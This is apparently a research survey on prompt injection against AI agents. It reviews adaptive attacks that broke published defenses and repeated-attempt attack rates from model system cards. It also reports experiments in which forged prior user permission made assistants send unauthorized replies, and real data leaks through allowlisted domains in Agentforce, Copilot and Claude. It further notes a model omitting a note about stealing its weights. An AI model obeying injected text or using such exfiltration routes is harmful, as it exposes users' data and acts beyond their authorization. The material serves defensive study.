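Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defense at all. In their view, a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors shouldn't count as secure in the way that encryption does.

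All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to working, selects the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers tried four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. The team found this unreliable, because swapping one word for another can have large and unpredictable effects.
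- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes attacks and whose weights the researchers update according to the scores.
- A search-based attacker keeps a population of attacks and has a language model suggest variations on the best ones.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The table groups the defenses by how they work. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the others mainly against prompt injection.

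| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks | What often gave way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% | The model accepted the malicious action as a step that the user's task required |
| Training | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% | The model took the attacker's text for a system prompt |
| Filters | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest | The text looked harmless out of context |
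| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON | The attack redefined the task, or stayed quiet during the check |

Meta SecAlign gives the clearest comparison. On AgentDojo, 2% of the fixed attacks against it succeeded, while the search-based attacker had a 96% success rate. The model's training had generalized to attacks it had never seen, but not to attacks written specifically against it.

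Other teams have had similar results with these training methods. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with access to the model's internals had a success rate of about 100% against StruQ on one benchmark. SecAlign retained some resistance, with attack success rates of 88% on that benchmark and 46% on another.

MELON repeats each run with the user's request hidden. An attacker who didn't know this still succeeded 76% of the time through persistence alone, because the search happened to find texts that worked only when the request was present. Knowing the design raised the rate to 95%.

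The automated attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt. An outsider usually wouldn't, so the automated results somewhat understate how well the filters work. But human attackers also got hundreds of injections past the filters. Many of these read like ordinary office notices, for example about a new company policy on keeping records. Nasr and colleagues note that a filter couldn't flag them without also flagging many more honest messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem predicts this trade-off for any forgery that matches a genuine request.

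On a subset of scenarios that both people and the search-based attacker tried, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, as a group, in 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the 100% doesn't measure how well a typical attacker would do. Still, the gap shows that surviving an automated attack is fairly weak evidence of security, and most developers' published figures come from automated attacks.

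We can't use these results to rank the twelve defenses, because the researchers tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The results also don't show how vulnerable today's leading models are, since most of the defenses were added to smaller or older models. Nasr and colleagues also suggest a kind of training that might do better. In image recognition, training against an attacker who kept improving gave lasting protection, at least against the kinds of attack used, while training on a fixed set of attacks never did. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* works roughly this way, with an attacker that keeps improving.

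### What repeated attempts add

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about persistent attackers. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, it reported results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs a public arena where thousands of people try to break leading models. Gray Swan built the benchmark from arena attacks that had worked on several models, so the set of attacks is fixed, but skilled people developed them by trial and error.

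The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Some competing models reached 92%. Narisetty and colleagues describe the Opus 4.5 figures as coding results, but Anthropic's system card says this benchmark covers general tool use and lists a separate test for coding.

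If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.047, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The observed rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, so the prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred.

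Differences between scenarios can explain the gap. If each attempt has a chance pᵢ of working in scenario i, the overall success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios. This expression climbs steeply at first as pᵢ rises and then levels off, so its average is at most the value that the formula gives for the average p. The two are equal only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable or k is 1.

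The reported attack success rates are almost exactly what we would see if 37% of scenarios resisted every attempt and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The overall rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The 37% could still be breakable. If one attempt in 10,000 worked in those scenarios, a hundred attempts would rarely reveal it, but a patient attacker with an automated tool could get through.

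The average can therefore mislead a company that runs a single agent, because its refund assistant is more like one scenario than like the whole benchmark. In this example, an attacker who sends 30 emails has a 90% chance of success if the assistant is in the vulnerable group and no chance if it is in the other group. The company can find out which group its assistant is in only by testing it.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, the attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. The formula predicts 45% for 200 attempts, and the actual rate should have been even higher because the attacker learned from its failures. It was much lower, apparently because the model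 resisted the attacks in most scenarios and was vulnerable in only a few. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same period, did much worse. Attacks on it succeeded 17.7% of the time with one attempt and 70.0% with 200.

These tests are small. The 200-attempt figures for coding are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 scenarios. The figures for computer use, where the agent operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking, are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios, so a single one would move the result by about 7 percentage points. That probably explains why the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic switched on extra safeguards.

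### Results by setting

Anthropic's later system cards show that an agent's vulnerability depends strongly on its task. For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded in coding over 200 attempts. In computer use, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The table also includes browser results for Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and the browser figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests. The coding results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), and the browser result for Opus 4.8 comes from *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*. The coding and computer-use figures for Opus 4.5, and the computer-use figures for the other two models, are from tests with extended thinking.

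| Setting | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% at 1 attempt, 10.0% at 200 | No figure |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% over 200 attempts | No figure |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 2.09%, with 200 attempts per scenario | No figure |
| Coding | Fable 5 | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario | No figure |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 0% at 1 and at 200 attempts | 0% at both |
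| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 | 57.1% at 200 |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 0.43% at 1 attempt | No figure |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the computer use test, but some did against its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after the first result, so the later test may have been harder, or Opus 4.6 may have been easier to fool. Either way, a company can infer little about the next model or the next attacker from a perfect score in one system card.

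The browser figures also measure different things. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of individual attacks that worked, counting only those the agent encountered. The 80.4% for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 119 of 148 environments. An attacker who succeeds on 8% of attempts may well eventually succeed at least once in most environments, so the two numbers don't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times worse.

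The same question affects the coding figures. If Fable 5's 0.41% counts individual attempts, 200 attempts at each scenario produced an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. Those successes could all have come from one or two weak scenarios, or been spread over as many as 82% of the scenarios.

Safeguards helped a great deal in the browser but much less in computer use, where an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded against Opus 4.6 more than half the time. In the browser, the additions for Opus 4.5 included a better system prompt, which depends on the model's cooperation, and a learned classifier that detects injections. Nasr and colleagues broke defenses of both kinds. The lower success rates show that the safeguards work against Anthropic's automated attacker, but not that they would stop people who set out to fool the classifier.

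Newer models resist attacks even better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar ones. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

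Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 ties with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters suggests this is hard to prevent because a tool result arrives with a marker showing that it came from elsewhere, while pasted text sits in the part of the conversation that the model has learned to obey. Provenance labels don't help with pasted text either. If the manager pastes the traveller's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the model has to work out from the wording alone where the manager's request ends.

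Resisting injections also doesn't make a model better at judging claims. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In their card, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external injection benchmark, but also reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A traveller who writes that the department head approved the refund is making such a claim.

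A model trained against prompt injection may learn to disregard suspicious text and also fail to tell the user that the text exists. When Anthropic tested early versions of Opus 4.5 in simulated environments, it found two cases in which the model left out relevant information. In one, the model didn't mention a fictional note from an earlier copy of itself about how to steal its weights. Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection had probably caused this.

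Other developers' models are harder to assess. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 gave no attack success rates by setting or for repeated attempts. OpenAI more recently reported a score of 97.13% against indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, but a company can't work out from this overall score what an attacker would achieve with 200 attempts, or whether the failures cluster in a few kinds of task.

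### An adaptive attack on Progent

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses, but none was a rule-based gate, although five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried to fill part of this gap with an adaptive attack on Progent.

The researchers targeted the language model that drafts Progent's rules. Their injection presented the malicious action as harmless, already authorized, and required by the task, in the hope that the model would add it to the permitted calls. They used Progent's default configuration, which allows such updates.

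They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and combined them with all of the attacker's goals. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served both as the agent and as the author of the rules. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

| Environment | Attack success, no gate | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
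| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers think the polite wording meant to persuade the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low figure may reflect a weak attack more than a strong gate.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. Eight Slack tasks with five goals each make 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% means about two successful attacks per run instead of four. The office environment contributes nothing to the comparison, because even without a gate the agent read the injections in calendar entries, ignored them and answered the user's question. The averages across the other environments are about 39% without a gate, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack.

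Progent also lowered the share of user tasks the agent finished under the standard attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Under the adaptive attack, the share was 25.8%. The agent finished about as many banking tasks as without Progent, but less than half as many Slack tasks and about half as many office tasks. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their test can establish little, because they tried one gate on one weak model with one attack template and ran no automated search for better wording. A stronger model would be able to carry out more of the attacker's instructions, but it might also write better rules. LaunchSafe also builds security tools around gates of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Progent's developers had earlier run their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and, according to Narisetty and colleagues,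 reported success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%. The two tests agree, but both involved far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking learned defenses.

### Attackers who change their goal

Learned defenses have a poor record and gates a good one, partly because strong teams have tried hard to break learned defenses and hardly anyone has tried hard to break gates. Learned defenses also had near-zero attack success rates before they faced adaptive attacks, so a low rate on fixed attacks shouldn't persuade us that gates would withstand adaptive ones.

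A better reason to expect a difference is that a gate's decision doesn't depend on the attacker's text. Almost any change in wording might help an attacker get past a filter, and the filter's reactions show which changes do. A gate that permits payments only to listed accounts will refuse an unlisted one however the email is phrased. A proof that a gate has such a property also holds against adaptive attackers.

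An attacker who adapts to a gate would therefore do better to change their goal than reword the attack. Suppose the refund assistant can pay only registered customers and at most $500 at a time. Nobody can get it to send $50,000 to an outside account. But someone could register as a customer and claim $400 for a trip that never took place, and every tool call the assistant made would be within the rules.

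AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goals in advance and counts an attack as successful only if it achieves one of them, so it can't detect an attack that achieves a different goal. In LaunchSafe's test, the attacker could rewrite the injection but couldn't switch to a smaller or more plausible payment. That restriction explains part of the gate's low score. Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment is an attack that uses only authorized actions.

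They also propose a fuller adaptive test of gates. Besides searching for better wording, the attacker should try to get untrusted data labeled as trusted, look for side channels, and write messages meant to make a person approve an action. The researchers would also count how often a gate requires approval, because frequent requests give an attacker more chances to fool someone.

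## Experiments on the cues models use to judge a source

Researchers can find out which part of a text led an agent to act by changing one thing at a time, such as a clause in an email or the name of a website, and checking whether the agent's decision changes. They can't learn this from an attack success rate.

### Permission the user never gave

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran four experiments of this kind. The first used the paired emails that defeated the Prompt Guard classifiers. One email in each pair includes a clause claiming prior permission, while the other omits it but may still say that an automated reply would be fine. They combined each email with two user requests, one for only a summary, in which case the assistant should send nothing, and one for a reply.

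They tested Llama 3.3 70B and the version of Meta SecAlign built from it. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Summary requested, no claim | Summary requested, false claim | Reply requested, no claim | Reply requested, claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorized replies than Llama, the model it came from. The false claim explains little of this, since it added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models often replied even without any claim. The system prompt may have encouraged them, because it included an instruction to send email without asking whenever that was appropriate, and the requests in the published examples are for little more than a confirmation.

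Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign learned in training to resist recognizable injection patterns, or that it was trained on the assumption that outside text should never lead to an action. Neither suggestion explains why the model would send more email than before.

SecAlign was also worse at warning the user. The researchers gave both models about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked for a summary with an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any injections, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

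In the forged-context experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both attacker and assistant in 150 scenarios where the user hadn't authorized any reply. A third model judged each response and gave the attacker feedback. The attacker had three separate runs per scenario, with up to 15 emails in each. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while the original emails had worked in one (0.67%). The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of the gain came from a better kind of email rather than persistence.

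The attacker most often forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. In one scenario, the assistant correctly flagged the original email as an injection in its reasoning. When the same permission appeared in a forged user message, the assistant treated it as something the user had "explicitly stated". The researchers had told the attacker to prefer this method, so its frequency doesn't show that other methods would fail.

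The successful emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. All these models are now at least a generation old. The assistant also could not check whether the user had written the quoted message. A company's software could do this by searching the user's sent mail.

In a variant, the attacker had to persuade the assistant without forging anything, for example by arguing that a delay would harm the user. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of scenarios, but the attacker often broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed, so the figure overstates how often argument alone works.

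### Past delegation and mixed requests

The other two experiments have no attacker. In the first, a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a particular person, without listing what the permission excludes. That person then asks for something the permission doesn't cover. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared assistants that received the uncovered request immediately with assistants that had first handled between one and ten ordinary requests. They used 300 scenarios involving email, code, project management and finance.

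In the second, a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks for two things. The user has authorized one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, a message to the outside contact. The researchers ran 100 such scenarios with and without a statement from the user that external messages need approval.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, without and with history | Unauthorized external messages, without and with a stated limit |
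| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% → 7.0% | 6% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% → 24.5% | 34% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% → 24.2% | No figure |
| GPT-5.2 | No figure | 65% → 12% |

The assistants carried out between 91.6% and 95.0% of permitted requests without the history and between 93.0% and 94.0% with it, so the history didn't simply make them more reluctant. A few examples of normal work apparently helped them infer what the user had meant to allow.

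In the mixed threads, the assistants treated permission for one request as covering the other because both arrived together. An external constraint could work better here than a stated limit. Software can compare a recipient's address with the company's domain and hold every outside message for approval, which would have stopped GPT-5.2's remaining 12%.

### How models tell roles apart

A forged quotation can fool a model that knows it is reading an email. A more basic failure is losing track of which text came from the user. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2025), Zverev and colleagues proposed measuring this by placing the same extra instruction either among the user's instructions or inside the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only in the first position.

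Ordinary models represent a word the same way whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) changes this by rotating the data's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. Models with this change scored better on Zverev and colleagues' measure, even without safety training.

Other experiments give a model two incompatible demands, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that putting one demand in the system prompt and the other in the user's message doesn't reliably determine which one the model follows. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that trained models learned to identify trusted text by the type of task and by how close the text was to the beginning of the input. A model that relies on position would pass any test that always puts the trusted text first, so training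 can seem more successful than it is.

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone whether a model has mistaken the source of an instruction or has identified it correctly and obeyed anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) therefore used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its answer. They then trained the probe to predict, from the activity at each token, which role's markers enclosed it. Because the passages were identical, the probe could rely only on differences in activity caused by the markers.

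The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The text's style had the same effect inside the model as the marker, and outweighed the marker when the two disagreed.

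The result for agents is more worrying. In four open-weight models, text written like a user's message kept a 76% to 88% probability of being user text even when the researchers marked it as a tool result, and its probability of being a tool result never exceeded 20%.

This confusion also predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues hid a request to upload a private file in web pages and varied only the text around it, which sometimes stated that the request came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts where the probe gave the request the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it gave the highest. The probe's estimate was available before the model wrote anything.

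This correlation doesn't prove that confusion causes obedience, because the text around the request may have changed its plausibility as well as its apparent role. A separate experiment gives better evidence about the effect of style. The researchers used injections that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase them while keeping the argument. Rephrasing reduced the injections' success rate from 61% to 10%.

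Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections by memorizing known attacks. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a model might misread the source of a request and still refuse it after judging that it doesn't serve the user. They also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate roles better.

The form in which a claim arrives can also affect how credible a model finds it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's color code and let it abstain. The model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, but in none of the 22 trials that could be scored when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant.

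But putting the false code in a tool result gave it no special influence. In a later version, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records and put both in the final message. The model then gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text. The earlier statement may have failed only because the model had no reason to treat it as a record.

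Marking the tool result as unchecked didn't help either. The model gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. Software can block an action by enforcing a provenance label, but a label that the model only reads may have no useful effect. Accepting the code may not have been a mistake, since the model had no other evidence. When Bronder gave it a tool for checking codes, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

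### Which sources models believe

Early work on credibility studied the text more than its publisher. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) collected 2,208 web paragraphs on 238 disputed questions. Models favored paragraphs that were relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references.

An accurate source can still mislead an agent if it only seems relevant. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave search agents additional documents that were true but answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. The refund assistant could make the same mistake by accepting a genuine approval for the traveller's previous trip. That approval would pass a signature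 check, so the software also has to check that the claim number matches.

Models do respond to who is speaking. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of choosing table A:

P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

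The facts and sources were invented, so the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned about them. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government bodies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, the models moved towards it by about 30 points on average and preferred it to the government's. When the researchers showed the table once but attributed it to two social media users, the models moved by only 6 points. The models therefore reacted mainly to the repeated text, which adds no evidence, and much less to a second person who agreed.

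Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found the opposite with agents that search the web. Their attacks worked better as more distinct sites agreed, but repeating one site had no effect. The results may differ because of the models or the task, since Schuster and colleagues used mostly small models and made them choose between two tables. Agreement between sites is poor evidence if one attacker can publish them all.

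Chen and colleagues put false pages into search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and checked whether 13 models recommended the attacker's product. Averaged over the models, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| What the attacker supplied | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| One page with forged credentials | 14.2% |
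| Several sites that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A forged authority, plus other pages that cite it | 37.2% |

These models almost never granted authority to a web page, but they often believed its content. Attack success rates ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

A model can have a low rate of being fooled because it rejects too much. In a smaller test about software for agents, Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real and widely used agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases that involved no attack. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

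In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial internet of 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still search for and read the true articles. It made only slightly more tool calls per question (6.61 instead of 6.45), and its stated confidence stayed high. In a small sample of people using the same search tool, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

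Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents rely too much on the top result, but they didn't test the false article in lower positions. Chen and colleagues varied the position and found that it hardly mattered. Shah and Ozgur's agents might have believed a detailed article wherever it appeared. The models in their test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Preferences for named outlets and shops

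A well-known name can outweigh the content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 12 models sets of three articles about the same news event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the larger models chose. Telling the models not to favor any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

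Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it appeared as the source of a health paper, but only 19% of the time for a computer vision paper. A source's reputation is useful evidence when an agent can't check a claim itself, but it becomes a problem when the agent has better evidence and still relies on reputation.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether models favor some websites over others, using real web searches for products, hotels and research papers. For each of 12 models, they compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page, then used the model's choices to classify websites as preferred, avoided or neutral. Ten of the models preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia.

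The researchers then paired results so that one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. It chose the worse result 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

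These figures may overstate the influence of the name. Song and colleagues classified the sites using the same models' choices, so a "preferred" site may just have had better listings in ways their list of requirements missed. Swapping the displayed sources rules out that explanation. The same text did better under a preferred source in every model and every kind of search, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

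Ordinary training can create such a preference by accident. Song and colleagues used direct preference optimization, the method behind SecAlign, to teach three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. In one version, one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the examples. The models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good, although training had rewarded only choosing the better product. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models developed no preference. Balanced examples also removed an existing preference for Amazon.

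An agent trained on a company's past refunds could learn a similar shortcut. If one department's claims were usually valid, the agent might start paying them without reading the receipts.

Agents also show preferences in what they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents cite sites with higher Tranco ranks than those in the search results they receive, and describes the cited sites as more authoritative. But Tranco ranks sites by popularity, which is a weak guide to whether a particular page is right.

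### What each method tells an auditor

An auditor who controls a model's inputs can show that a cue matters by changing only that cue. This works on any model, including one that a company rents and can't inspect. The result applies to the model version and kind of input tested, and detecting rare failures takes large samples. To be 95% confident that an agent pays fewer than 1 in 1,000 forged claims of a certain kind, an auditor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

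The rate can also vary between tests. When Bronder repeated the first tool-result experiment four days later, Opus 5 gave the false code in 7 of 24 trials instead of 14. Chance could explain the drop, but so could an unannounced change in how Anthropic was running the model, and an outsider can't tell which.

Asking a model which sources it trusts takes less work than observing its choices, but is less reliable. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the reverse of the actual one. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers after an attack had corrupted them. The models' ratings were 0.31 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of an independent model.

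A model can also judge a source correctly for a poor reason. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that rightly gave an unreliable website a low rating, but only because it had no information about the site. It would presumably have rated a reliable new site the same way.

Auditors can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. Song and colleagues noticed that when a listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. If that were the whole reason, adding the same price to both listings should remove the preference. Doing so reduced Tulu 3 8B's choices of the preferred shop from 87.6% to 59.3%, so assumptions about price explained much of its preference. Qwen3.5 27B's choices fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so something else was mostly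 responsible.

Probes can reveal confusion before it leads to an action, but like TaskTracker, they need access to the model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues' probes also measure only which role a text seems to have. They can't show whether the model treats the text as true, or whether it should.

| Claim about a model | Can an auditor check it today? | How, or what is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
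| A named source changes its decisions | Yes | Swap the names and keep the text and order the same |
| It rarely acts on forged approvals of a known kind | Yes, for one version | Test a large sample, along with genuine approvals |
| Its stated reason led to its choice | Partly | Changing the relevant fact can refute the reason but can't show that it is complete |
| It knows which text the user wrote | Partly | Researchers have tested role probes on only four open-weight models |
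| Its trust in a source is justified | Only with independent facts | Someone needs a record of how often the source is right |
| It will recognize a new kind of forgery | No | Tests cover only the cues that somebody thought to vary |

In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every forged authority and every false consensus, but in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test it accepted forged permission in 145 of 150 scenarios. An auditor who ran only the first test would have missed the second result.

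## How constraints and model judgment have failed in deployed agents

In the best-documented data leaks from AI agents, a model followed text that an outsider had written, and a rule outside the model then let the data leave. Researchers describe the rule's failure more precisely because they can point to the setting that caused it. They usually explain the model's failure in a sentence or two about models confusing instructions with data.

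### Allowlists

In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an outsider could put instructions in an enquiry form on a company's website, and the agent would follow them when it later processed the enquiry. To get customer data out, the attacker also needed a site that Salesforce's software would contact. Loading an image, for example, sends its host site a request that can contain data. Salesforce's software had an allowlist of sites from which its pages could load images and other content.

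One domain on the list had expired, and anyone could have bought it, according to Noma's explanation in Salesforce Ben. The software compared names correctly, but the people who wrote the list had assumed that each domain's owner would stay the same. Salesforce took back the domain and began checking the links its agents produce against a list of trusted addresses, from which somebody still has to remove lapsed domains.

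Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a different weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. A single email could make Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defenses. Microsoft's trained classifier for injections missed the email because it was worded like an ordinary business request to its human recipient. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing a link. Microsoft's allowlist would have blocked the attacker's own server, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any web address it receives. Aim Labs used that service to pass the data on.

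Here the mistaken assumption was that a permitted site wouldn't forward requests to a forbidden one. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A similar assumption failed at Anthropic later that year. Claude could by then run code with network access, and the default setting, "package managers only", limited that code to a short list of domains, including the one programs use to reach Anthropic's own services. In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, by the researcher Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, showed that an injection could make Claude upload a user's private data through that domain to the attacker's Anthropic account. The key sent with an upload determines which account receives it, and the attacker supplied the key. A comparable gate on the refund assistant would check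 that every payment goes through the company's bank, but not whose account receives it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then reversed the decision five days later. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday work, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same flaw there. InfoQ (2026) describes the eventual fix, a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so another account's key no longer works. InfoQ concludes that allowlisting a domain gives an agent access to every function behind it.

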